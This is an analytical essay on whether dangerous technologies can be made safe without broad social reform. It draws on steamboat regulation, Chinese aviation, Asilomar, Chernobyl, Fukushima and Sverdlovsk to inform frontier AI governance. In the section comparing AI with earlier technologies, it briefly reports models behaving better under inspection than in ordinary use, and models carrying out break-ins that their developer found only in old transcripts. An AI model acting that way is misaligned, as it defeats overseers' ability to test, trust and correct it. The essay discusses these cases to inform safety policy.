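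This evidence is weak. The main estimate is based on 80 observations and falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. A second method gives a significant result but uses only six countries, because the other four had either a recorded incident in every year or none at all. Niu also accepts that digital governments might be safer. A clean record could mean that a government prevents failures or that it hides them.

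A clean record has sometimes been misleading. Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated system to demand money from welfare recipients, and the Netherlands wrongly pursued families over childcare benefits. Both countries scored very highly for digital government, yet in both the harm built up for a long time before it received much public attention. Conversely, a country whose journalists can investigate freely may appear to have more AI failures than one whose journalists can't, even if its systems are safer.

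So a low incident count, in either an honest or a corrupt country, would not by itself show whether honesty makes AI safer. A fairer test would need outcomes that are hard to hide, or inspectors who search for failures the same way in every country.

### Rules on paper

The measures governments have put in place are easier to compare. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) assesses the readiness of 24 countries to govern frontier AI. Its writing group came mainly from Chinese research institutions, and its contributors included AI companies such as Baidu and Alibaba Cloud. Thirteen of the countries are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income, and the other three, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, are poorer.

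The researchers searched public records for answers to 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has a law on AI or a channel for reporting incidents. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. They describe countries in the top two tiers as having "relatively stable arrangements". The table shows how common such arrangements were at the end of August 2026.

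| Area of governance | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Under 40% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
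| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | About a fifth |

Governments have therefore made more progress in writing standards than in controlling the use of dangerous systems. The shortage of incident reporting also makes it harder to learn which rules work. High-income countries were better prepared overall, while the two poorer groups were about equally far behind. This fits the view that wealth helps a country govern AI, but the poorest group is too small to represent the rest of the world, and poorer countries may have different priorities.

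The World Internet Conference gives no overall scores or rankings, and warns that a country may have an arrangement even if no evidence of it was found. Some indicators require proof of action. For example, to reach the second-highest tier for laws and policies, a country needs a rule on AI and at least one investigation, penalty or similar action over a specific product, whether or not the action made anyone safer.

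The assessment thus measures arrangements rather than outcomes, as the pandemic preparedness indices did. Bollyky and colleagues argue that those indices failed to account for poor leadership and dysfunctional politics. The AI assessment could have the same flaw, because none of its 130 questions covers corruption, public trust or how much harm AI has done.

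## Have dangerous technologies been made safe without wider social reform?

Comparisons across countries can't settle whether safety strictly requires equality or good government, but one clear counterexample would show that it doesn't. American steamboats, Chinese airlines and early genetic engineering are promising candidates. People usually cite them as successes, so they can show that safety without wider reform is possible, but not that it is common.

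### Steamboat boilers

By the 1820s, steamboats were carrying growing numbers of people on the Mississippi and its tributaries, and their boilers often exploded. Nobody was sure why, so the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that the institute's researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved several popular theories, including the idea that water split into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler and the hydrogen then exploded.

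The institute finished its work in 1836 and gave Congress a draft law. Congress passed a law only in 1838, after an explosion near Cincinnati killed 151 people, and left out nearly all of the institute's technical advice. The 1838 law worked badly, according to the legal scholar Mashaw (2008). Inspectors were appointed by judges who often knew little about boats or the applicants. Their only instruction on boilers was to decide whether they were fit for use. Owners paid $5 for each boiler inspection and, because boats passed through many districts, could choose the most lenient inspector on the route. Negligent crews could also be charged with manslaughter under the law, but juries were reluctant to convict. Prosecutors brought only 18 cases under the law in its first ten years and won nine. Six of the nine people convicted later had their penalties reduced or cancelled.

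A second law, in 1852, created a real inspectorate for passenger boats. Inspectors now received a salary, and the fees went to the Treasury. They could arrive without notice, and licensed engineers and pilots as well as boats. Every year they tested each boiler by pumping in water at one and a half times its permitted working pressure. Owners who disliked one district's repair order could no longer get another district to change it. Nine supervising inspectors heard appeals, wrote further rules and published yearly accident figures.

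The inspectors reported 1,571 deaths on the western rivers in the five years before the law and 315 in the five years after. But the earlier number came from newspapers, which probably exaggerated. In the late 1850s, newspaper totals were nearly twice the inspectors' own. Langlois and his co-authors built a better series from shipping directories and estimates of how far people travelled. The table combines their yearly figures into three periods. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried for one mile.

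| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths from explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1831–1837, before any federal safety law | 20 | 189 |
| 1839–1852, under the 1838 law | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–1860, under the 1852 law | 2.3 | 28 |

Steamboat travel was becoming safer before the government had a serious inspectorate. The historian John Burke argued in 1966 that the unregulated industry had failed to make boats safe and that federal law did so. Langlois and colleagues reply that boilers had been getting safer all along, as mechanics refined the machinery and ownership passed to fewer people, who had more reason to supervise their crews. They found no effect from the 1838 law but a clear effect from the 1852 law. Their estimates imply that there would have been about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860 if the earlier trends had continued, but there were only 47. The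 estimated benefit shrank from 77% fewer explosions per mile in 1853 to 42% fewer in 1860, so the law seems to have brought forward some improvement that would have come anyway.

The inspectors may not deserve all the credit even for that, because a new pump came into wide use just before 1852. It kept water flowing to the boilers while a boat was docked, when most explosions happened. But Mashaw points out that France had had more advanced technical rules since 1823, which Americans knew about. He concludes that the 1852 law worked better than its predecessor mainly because it created permanent inspectors with the power to grant licences and make rules.

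These inspectors worked in an extremely unequal society. Slavery was legal in much of the country, and two years before the boiler law Congress had passed a harsher law for recapturing people who escaped. The federal government was also often corrupt. In the 1830s, insiders had profited from advance knowledge of which banks would receive public money. The steamboat board formally belonged to the Treasury but mostly ran itself. It had twice turned down a safety device whose inventor had influential friends. When he persuaded the Treasury secretary to request a report on the device, the board answered that it would not work. This is good evidence that one agency can be honest and competent when the administration around it isn't.

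The boats became safer but were still dangerous. Explosions killed 578 people on the western rivers between 1853 and 1860, and in 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana*, an overloaded steamboat, exploded and killed more than 1,000. Per mile, the death rate from explosions after 1852 was about the same as that of American cars in 1987, although the car figure counts vehicle-miles and the steamboat figure leaves out fires and sinkings. The 1852 law also did less for the crews of freight boats, ferries and tugs, which stayed under the weak 1838 rules.

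### Learning from crashes in the air

Fatal accidents in commercial aviation have become much rarer per flight over the past half century. Better aircraft explain part of this, but the industry is also unusually thorough in learning from failure. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. It is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, so it can blame the FAA when the FAA is at fault. Pilots and air traffic controllers can also report their own mistakes in confidence to a programme run by NASA. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally does not punish unintentional violations reported this way. The industry can therefore learn from near misses that nobody outside the cockpit would have noticed.

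An international treaty, the Chicago Convention, extends some of this to other countries. The country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country that made the aircraft takes part. *China turned around its air safety record, but how safe is it?* reports that investigators must release a preliminary report within 30 days. Governments do not always publish the investigators' findings. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (November 2026) described complaints that national agencies publish too few accident reports to produce useful safety recommendations.

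None of these arrangements requires a country to be equal or democratic. China is a good test of whether they can work without political reform, because it is a one-party state and had one of the world's worst air safety records in the early 1990s.

### China's airlines

In the second half of 1992, five crashes killed 310 people in China. *China's Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) reported that state-controlled newspapers quoted officials who blamed lax procedures and criticised the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) with unusual bluntness. The CAAC had previously run the airlines as well as overseeing them. *Celebrating a History of Excellence* (Kraus, 2010) describes how it gave up their daily operation between 1987 and 1991 and became a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. By 1994 the country had 40 airlines, and the new regulator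 was struggling to keep up.

The CAAC, China's aviation regulator, announced a safety crackdown in July 1994. Lewis, a journalist at FlightGlobal, reported that China had only one accident in the next three years, with 35 deaths, compared with seven crashes and more than 500 deaths in the two years before. The improvement didn't last. Fuller, in *China's Air Safety Overhaul*, describes crash rates as stubbornly high in the late 1990s, and fatal crashes continued until 2002. Large crashes are rare, so three good years were weak evidence of lasting safety. A joint American and Chinese review in 1997 was a better guide. It found that the CAAC met international standards for oversight but would need more resources as air travel grew.

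In 2002, China's leaders put Yang Yuanyuan in charge of the CAAC. Fuller explains that Yang could shut down airlines that broke the rules and dismiss ineffective regulators, and would lose the job if safety did not improve. Yang sent Chinese officials and managers to train abroad and let foreign investigators visit crash sites. Yang also let the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' global trade body, audit Chinese airlines and publish the results.

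Foreign companies and regulators helped partly out of self-interest. Boeing and Airbus gave free training because a dangerous industry would eventually buy fewer aircraft. The FAA wanted Chinese planes flying to the United States to be safe, and the Chinese authorities knew that the FAA could bar them. The FAA had begun training Chinese officials in 1982 and opened an office in Beijing in 1993. Kraus, the FAA's own historian, who may overstate its role, lists American grants of about $3.5 million between 2004 and 2006 for a joint programme with aviation companies, which is a small sum for an industry of this size.

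By the late 2000s, Chinese airlines had lower rates of fatal accidents than American or European ones, according to Fuller. A crash in 2010 killed 44 people. The Independent's *China crash rare disaster for state-run airlines* reported in 2022 that China had no commercial flight crash with more than five deaths between that accident and the crash of China Eastern flight 5735, which killed all 132 people on board. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, put China's accident rate for large commercial aircraft between 2008 and 2021 far below the global rate.

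The count of fatal crashes is probably about right, because a government would find it hard to hide the crash of a large passenger jet. Relatives would notice, and foreign companies built most of the planes. There is much less reason to trust official accounts of why planes crash, or of near misses that only insiders know about.

Flight 5735 shows how much the Chinese government can still withhold. It has published no final report on the crash, and when a Chinese citizen asked for the progress report in 2025, the CAAC refused, citing "national security and social stability", according to Fear of Landing's *Fuel Switches in the Cutoff Position on China Eastern flight 5735* (2026). In spring 2026, in response to a request under American freedom of information law, the National Transportation Safety Board released recorder data showing that the fuel switches for both engines moved to the cutoff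 position at 29,000 feet. A former Australian investigator told Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026) that the movement looked deliberate, though the data alone don't establish who moved the switches or why. If a pilot did cut off the fuel, airlines elsewhere could learn from a full account of what led up to it.

The Communist Party kept its monopoly on power throughout this improvement, the overhaul did not redistribute income, and some corruption remained in the industry. ch-aviation's *China Eastern Airlines ex-chair gets 14 years for bribery* (2026) reports that a court sentenced a former chairman of the airline in November 2026. China Eastern nevertheless had no fatal crash between November 2004 and March 2022. So China's record is strong evidence against the claim that a dangerous technology can be safe only in a democratic, equal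 or largely honest society.

China's success in making air travel safer is not evidence against the need for good governance within the industry, because its reforms separated the regulator from the airlines, gave it real powers and exposed it to outside checks. These reforms succeeded only after a weaker attempt had failed. China's achievement is also less impressive because it bought aircraft that foreign companies had designed and foreign regulators had certified, and it could copy rules that other countries had spent decades improving.

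### The Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that altered laboratory bacteria might cause new diseases. Leading researchers called for a pause in such work. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss how to proceed. Alexander Capron, who took part, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that most participants were nonetheless excited to get on with the research.

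Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while more dangerous work needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside them. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this approach for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared diseases did not appear. Scientists who ignored the guidelines risked losing public money, so the rules could be enforced to some extent without a new inspectorate.

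The scientists agreed so quickly partly because the organisers had kept most social questions off the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), wrote that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends", and excluded possible abuses of the research and ethical issues such as human genetic intervention.

Recombinant DNA research has a clean safety record, but that may be because the danger was small. If the research was as dangerous as some scientists feared, its record is a second strong counterexample to the claim that dangerous technologies cannot be made safe without wider social reform. Steamboats and airliners were clearly dangerous, because they had killed hundreds of people before safety reforms. The Asilomar conference is therefore better evidence that scientists can agree on narrow rules than that those rules prevented a disaster.

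Opinions were divided at the fiftieth anniversary. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, credits genetic engineering and Asilomar with modern insulin, which altered microbes now produce. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that self-regulation protected scientists' independence in the short run but eventually made the public distrust them. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor at the University of Michigan, suggests that self-regulation may have made scientists less able to take the wider world's concerns seriously, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025).

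The organisers of the February 2025 anniversary meeting tried to answer this criticism. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* describes more than 300 participants, including social scientists, artists and regulators, and an agenda that covered biological weapons. GMWatch reported that 49 organisations still signed an open statement challenging the democratic legitimacy of any proposals the meeting might produce. Inf'OGM, a French group that monitors genetically modified organisms, notes that participants issued no joint statement. A wider agenda may make agreement harder, though two meetings fifty years apart are weak evidence for that.

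Most of these criticisms are about who should decide and what research is for. They do not show that leaving out social questions caused accidents. Distrust could still affect safety later, for instance if people refused vaccines during an outbreak. Leaving out deliberate abuse is a more direct problem, because sealed laboratories and weak bacteria do not stop a scientist who wants to make a weapon. That gap matters for AI too, but a government can close it by adding security checks to the safety rules, without making society more equal.

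### Which of these conditions does AI share?

The table sets out what did the work in each case and what made it easier.

| | Steamboats | Airliners | Recombinant DNA | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow institution | Salaried inspectors who licensed boats and crews | Regulators, separate crash investigators and confidential reporting | Guidelines tied to research funding | Disclosure laws, company frameworks and outside evaluators |
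| Accidents | Frequent and visible | Rare now, but visible | No known epidemic | Small failures, often hard to see |
| Who bears the loss | Owners, crews and passengers | Airlines, crews and passengers | Laboratory staff first, then the public | Mostly people outside the lab |
| Ease of testing | A pressure test shows whether a boiler holds | Long experience with similar aircraft | Scientists can study the bacteria in sealed laboratories | Models may behave differently when tested |

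Newspapers eagerly reported steamboat explosions, and the deaths helped push Congress to act. AI failures are often less visible, and Anthropic discovered break-ins by its own models only by searching old transcripts. Developers could still learn a great deal from such failures if somebody looks for them and reports them. Aviation's confidential reporting is a better model for this than steamboat inspection, because too many people would die if developers had to learn from several engineered pandemics how to prevent them.

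Visible deaths from steamboat explosions did not bring quick reform. The first major explosion was in 1816, but Congress did not pass an effective safety law until 1852, when the Franklin Institute's findings on boiler explosions had been available for 16 years. If governments respond to AI at that pace, technical knowledge about how to make it safe could go unused for many years.

AI models are also harder to test than boilers, because some can behave better under inspection than in ordinary use. Inspectors in 1852 also worked with a fairly settled technology. The western steamboat engine had reached its basic form by the end of the 1830s, so a good rule stayed useful for years. Frontier AI changes so fast that a safety test can become outdated before a regulator adopts it.

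Steamboat pilots and crews had a personal reason to avoid accidents, since they were on board. Owners stood to lose their boats, and by 1842 insurers had stopped covering losses from boiler explosions. These incentives weren't enough to make steamboats safe. Hundreds of people died in explosions in the decade after insurers stopped this coverage, probably because owners and engineers misjudged the danger or took chances to save time. An AI lab's staff would also suffer in a global catastrophe, but most of the people harmed would be outsiders, and smaller failures may do the lab little harm.

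China's example is the hardest to repeat with AI. China could learn from experienced regulators, and a foreign government could keep its airlines out of a valuable market. No country has decades of experience in regulating frontier AI. Governments can threaten to ban the sale of an unsafe model, but that gives them less control over how a lab uses it internally. A regulator in the United States or China would therefore need to develop many of its own tests, get access to the labs, and have enough political support to stop a powerful domestic company.

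## Have secrecy and captured regulators caused technological disasters?

Steamboats and Chinese airlines became much safer once inspectors had real power over the companies that ran them. If independent inspection caused this improvement, industries without it should have had avoidable disasters. The usual examples are Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union and Fukushima in Japan. Both equipment and institutions failed in each case, so the test is whether better institutions would have corrected the technical fault in time.

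### The fault at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. According to the European Nuclear Society, the explosion killed two workers, and 28 firefighters and clean-up workers died of acute radiation sickness within three months. A 2005 report from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put the eventual death toll at up to 4,000.

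The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that could become unstable because steam increased its power. Its cooling water absorbed some of the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going. When the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer, so the reaction sped up and made more steam.

The emergency shutdown had a worse flaw. Operators stopped the reactor by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into it, which took 18 seconds for a full descent. A length of graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water, hung below each absorber. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of its channel, so the shutdown could speed up the reaction in the lower part of the core for the first few seconds. The rules required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. Research after the accident found that with the equivalent of only seven, the shutdown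 would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

The operators had raised nearly all the rods before the test. One of them pressed the emergency button, for a reason nobody has established, and the power surged. The IAEA's revised report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, concludes that the rods were probably decisive, though what started the surge is uncertain.

Soviet engineers had discovered the rods' effect more than two years earlier, in late 1983, while starting up two new reactors: one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the one that later exploded. A scientific institute in Moscow warned that the effect was extremely dangerous. In 1984, the chief designers told every RBMK plant that they intended to limit how many rods operators could fully raise, but they never imposed the limit or changed the rods. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions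 would never occur.

Secrecy is only part of the explanation, since the plants had received the designers' letter. But nobody told the operators that the shutdown might fail. They thought the 15-rod minimum was there to keep power even across the core. They couldn't easily check whether they were meeting it, because the computer that did the calculation was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. The Chernobyl staff also didn't know what had caused a similar, smaller accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975. INSAG-7 blames poor communication between the organisations that ran the plants.

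The clearest concealment came after the Chernobyl accident. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists blamed the operators and left out the fault in the control rods. The IAEA's first report largely accepted this account. According to Nuclear Engineering International, so did many Western nuclear professionals, who were trying to reassure the public that such an accident couldn't happen in their own countries. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987, after Western analysts had proposed it because their calculations did not otherwise match the power surge.

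INSAG-7 withdrew several of the charges against the operators:

| Charge in 1986 | INSAG-7's view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor at a forbidden low power | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| They switched off the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had approved this, and it probably did not affect the accident |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Normal procedures required this at low power |
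| They left too few rods in the core | They did, and it was more dangerous than they knew |

The revised report blames the design, the operators and the wider system of regulation, but does not specify how much each contributed. It blames the design more than the first report did, but still calls the operators' critical actions "most ill judged". When the operators could not reach the planned power of 700 megawatts, they changed the test on the spot and ran it at 200.

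INSAG-7 also finds that the whole Soviet nuclear industry lacked a *safety culture*, a term the IAEA's advisers coined after Chernobyl for attitudes and practices that put safety first, from the control room up to the government. The national regulator was only three years old and belonged to the same state authorities that built the plants and produced the electricity. INSAG-7 reprints the findings of a Soviet commission, which concluded that the reactor's design broke Soviet safety rules and that the authorities approved it anyway. This resembles regulatory capture, except that the regulator served another part of the state instead of a private industry.

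The same commission reports that the IAEA's advisers considered a safety culture a precondition for nuclear safety. That is a strong claim about one part of governance, how seriously institutions treat nuclear risks, but it does not require democracy or equality. After the accident, the Soviet Union, still a one-party state, added absorbers to its RBMK reactors and developed an emergency system that could insert its rods in 2.5 seconds. It could have made such changes in 1983 if someone with enough authority had acted on the warning.

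### Three Mile Island

The United States had its own serious nuclear accident in March 1979, when a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but very little radiation escaped, and researchers have found no clear effect on public health. This was largely because the reactor had a strong containment building, which Chernobyl did not have, so the difference in deaths between the two accidents is poor evidence for the benefits of openness.

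The institutional failures had more in common. In 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made the same mistake. An engineer at the company that made both reactors warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. A free press and elected government did not ensure that operators learned what the manufacturer's engineers knew.

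The American regulator was also too close to its industry. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974 partly to separate regulation from the promotion of nuclear power, but five years later one of its commissioners described it as "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident, quoted this remark and found that licensing new plants had distracted the NRC from safety. If a problem affected several plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and then license a plant without solving it.

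The United States responded differently from the Soviet Union. The Kemeny Commission published its findings within seven months of the Three Mile Island accident. Before the end of 1979, the companies that ran American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because they realised an accident at any plant could ruin them all. INPO sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect each plant. It grades the plants and spreads lessons from faults and near misses, but keeps its inspection reports from the public. Companies can therefore be frank with one another, though outsiders can't easily judge how strict the inspections are.

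Mutual inspection in the nuclear industry worked better when backed by a regulator that could close a plant. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism helped force out the company's leaders only after the shutdown.

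American reactors became more reliable. They averaged 2.38 significant safety events each in 1985 and 0.10 in 1997. The typical plant also went from producing about 63% of its possible output in 1980 to about 90% in 2000, so plants did not reduce faults by producing less. It's hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC tightened its rules and companies improved their equipment and training over the same period. Every company that ran a reactor also joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare.

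The Americans had published their findings on Three Mile Island, so the Soviet Union could have learned from that accident too. But in INSAG-7's foreword, the IAEA's director general notes that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons, which included studying operating experience systematically and training operators better.

### Fukushima

Japan in 2011 was a rich democracy with moderate income inequality and little everyday corruption. On 11 March, a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami over the sea defences of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The flooding cut power to the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

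In 2012, an independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident man-made. It found that the government, the regulators and Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, had colluded and had failed to protect the public. The regulator and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power. In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. The company asked for further study instead of building defences, and gave the regulator the figure only days before the accident.

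Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Haruki Madarame, who chaired a separate government safety commission, told parliament in 2012 that Japan had wasted time on excuses for not meeting improved global standards. Kingston quotes this testimony in *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis* and blames both TEPCO and the agency for mismanaging the risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American think tank, argued that the plant would have withstood the tsunami if its design had kept up with the best safety practice.

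But the regulator can't explain why the Onagawa plant survived, because Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi had the same regulator and similar reactors (The Japan Times, *Culture of safety can make or break nuclear power plants*, 2014). Onagawa was closer to the earthquake, and the tsunami was higher there, at 14.3 metres compared with 13.1 metres at Fukushima Daiichi (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2014). Its operator, Tohoku Electric, had built the reactors 14.7 metres above the sea, although early estimates put the region's past tsunamis at only about 3 metres on average. TEPCO's reactors at Fukushima Daiichi stood at about 10 metres.

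Both articles attribute the difference to the companies' safety cultures. Luck also played a part, since a wave half a metre higher would have reached Onagawa's site. Still, the comparison suggests that a cautious company can stay safe under a weak regulator. A strong regulator matters most for less cautious companies, and Japan's regulator failed to make TEPCO build better defences.

Fukushima shows that democracy and moderate inequality are not enough to make a dangerous industry safe, though they could still be necessary. It also shows that one industry can be governed much worse than the country as a whole, just as Chinese aviation came to be governed better than China's political system would suggest. Japan's response also focused on the industry's regulator. In 2012, it replaced the agency with one outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

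### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. The source was Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city, but officials blamed contaminated meat. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, report that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent serving a plant where the Soviet Union produced anthrax as a weapon. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* adds that the machines ran for several hours without the filter.

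American intelligence agencies soon rejected the official story, but they could not send anyone to investigate. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, doubted the agencies' evidence. In 1988, after Soviet doctors presented autopsy data in the United States, he called the meat explanation "completely plausible". Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief during the outbreak, admitted as Russia's president in 1992 that the military had caused it.

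Meselson then led a team to the city. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers reconstructed the outbreak from a compensation list of 68 names, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with families. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) worked out where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running south from the laboratory. Farther along the same line, livestock had died in six villages up to 50 kilometres away.

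The wind direction and the movements of five patients date the release to Monday 2 April. The five lived and worked outside the area but had attended military classes there, starting that day. The wind blew along the strip for most of the day and hardly ever during the rest of the month. Some victims fell ill weeks later. American analysts had attributed these cases to a second wave of infections from meat, but Meselson and colleagues found that a single release could explain them, because spores can survive in the lungs for weeks.

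Doctors did not confirm that the disease was anthrax until 11 April, nine days after the leak. The team listed 66 deaths and could date 62 of them, of which 21 had occurred by the end of 11 April. At least 27 of the people who died fell ill only after that day. If the military had warned doctors at once, the doctors could have given antibiotics to people downwind before most or all of these victims had symptoms. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* also concludes that local health authorities might have saved more lives if they had known what they were facing.

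Nobody can say how many. It isn't clear how soon the laboratory noticed the missing filter. Health workers did treat patients' households and, from mid-April, vaccinate most eligible adults in the district, but they also spent time testing meat and disinfecting kitchens, while posters warned people about the wrong danger.

Secrecy contributed less directly to the leak itself, because staff in an open laboratory can also forget a filter. But in 1972 the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so it could not let outsiders inspect a plant that was breaking it. The concealment also helped the programme continue. According to Wampler and Blanton, the Soviet Union set up a new plant in Kazakhstan, which produced a strain of anthrax three times as lethal.

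### What would a fair comparison look like?

People study these accidents because they were disasters, which can make secrecy look more dangerous than it is. Suppose that 80 of 100 plants are secretive and 20 are open, and that 5% of plants in each group have a disaster. Four of the five disasters will happen at secretive plants, even though secrecy made no difference. More than a dozen other RBMK reactors were running in 1986 with the same flaws and under the same system, and none of them exploded.

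Investigators also look much harder for ignored warnings after a disaster. Engineers at plants that haven't had one probably write alarming letters too, but no commission publishes them. Researchers can't tell how much ignoring a warning raises the risk of an accident unless they know how often warnings are ignored and no accident follows.

Secretive states can also hide their accidents, which biases the record in the opposite direction. The Soviet Union concealed a large 1957 explosion of nuclear waste in the Urals for decades. If it had survived, many people might still believe its claim that tainted meat caused the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

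Despite these biases, the cases are useful because they show how particular failures happened. At Chernobyl, investigators can identify the warning, the people who needed it and the repair that would have helped. That is good evidence that poor governance contributed to the accident, but we can't use it to estimate how much secrecy raises the risk at an average plant.

The danger of secrecy also depends on who lacks the information. Chernobyl's operators needed to know about the control rods, whether or not the public knew. The US Navy shares little about its reactors with the public, yet it reports that it has never had a reactor accident. Its reactor programme is known for strict training and for requiring staff to report faults to their superiors. The Navy's record is hard for outsiders to check, but it suggests that candour within an organisation may matter more for preventing accidents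 than publicity.

None of these cases supports the claim that economic equality makes technology safer. The Soviet Union had fairly equal incomes by international standards, but power was unequal. Unequal power may have made it easier to ignore people in danger, but having an elected government did not prevent collusion in Japan.

A fairer study would begin with a list of similar facilities, including those that never had an accident. Researchers would rate how secretive each one was and how independent its regulator was, without knowing its safety record. They would then compare accidents per year of operation, allowing for differences in design and natural hazards. *The Fukushima disaster and Japan's nuclear plant vulnerability in comparative perspective* (2013) does part of this by comparing 89 coastal nuclear plants worldwide on their height above the sea, sea walls, protection of backup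 generators and the heights of past waves. Japanese plants were relatively poorly protected, but protection varied widely both within Japan and elsewhere. Older plants and those belonging to the largest companies seemed especially exposed.

This fits the idea that large companies can resist regulators, but large companies may simply have built their plants earlier. The study did not measure capture, so its data can't show which explanation is right. Researchers studying AI could avoid this gap by recording now how each lab handles staff warnings and how much power its overseers have, before anyone knows which labs will have serious accidents.

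## When has safety depended on sharing costs and benefits?

Even with inspectors and open records, societies still have to decide who pays when something goes wrong and who pays to prevent it. Governments have used some laws and treaties to change who pays, partly in the hope of making people safer. How well these worked depended heavily on who could control the danger.

### Compensation for injured workers

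Around 1900, American employers lost little when a worker was hurt. The worker usually had to sue, and courts tended to reject the claim if the worker had accepted the risk, was partly at fault, or had been hurt by another employee's actions. *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* summarises surveys from the period, which found that families recovered money in only about half of workplace deaths.

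Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states adopted workers' compensation, under which employers paid for injuries at work regardless of fault. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) describes New Jersey's 1911 law, which gave a dead worker's family 45% of the lost wage for up to 300 weeks. For a worker on the average wage, this was worth about two and a half years' pay. Under the old rules, families could expect about half a year's pay on average.

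Reformers hoped that workers' compensation laws would lead employers to prevent more accidents by making accidents cost them more. Insurers also charged safer firms less. But in coal mining, Price Fishback found that the laws were associated with a 28% higher death rate. He studied 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930, allowing for differences in coal prices, machinery, strikes and mining regulations. A second researcher, using a slightly different sample, put the increase at 19%.

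In manufacturing, the laws seem to have helped or made little difference. A study of 26 states between 1900 and 1940 linked the laws to fewer deaths from machinery. When another researcher added more controls, some versions of the analysis showed a smaller reduction that could have been due to chance.

Fishback and Kantor think the difference depends on who could prevent accidents cheaply. Mine owners paid miners by the ton, so a miner who stopped to prop up the roof lost income. Compensation would cover some of his family's loss if the roof fell, so he had less reason to take care. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Miners worked in scattered, remote rooms, and owners found it cheaper to pay claims than to hire enough supervisors to check every roof. A factory foreman could watch sixty workers far more easily, and the company could put guards on blades and gears.

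Faster work probably can't explain the whole 28% increase in coal deaths. Boal's *Work intensity and worker safety in early twentieth-century coal mining* (2018) estimates, from data on about 500 mines, that deaths rose by about half a percent for each 1% increase in the pace of work. By that estimate, miners would have had to work more than 50% faster to raise deaths that much. They may also have neglected precautions in other ways, or mines may have reported deaths more fully once families could claim compensation.

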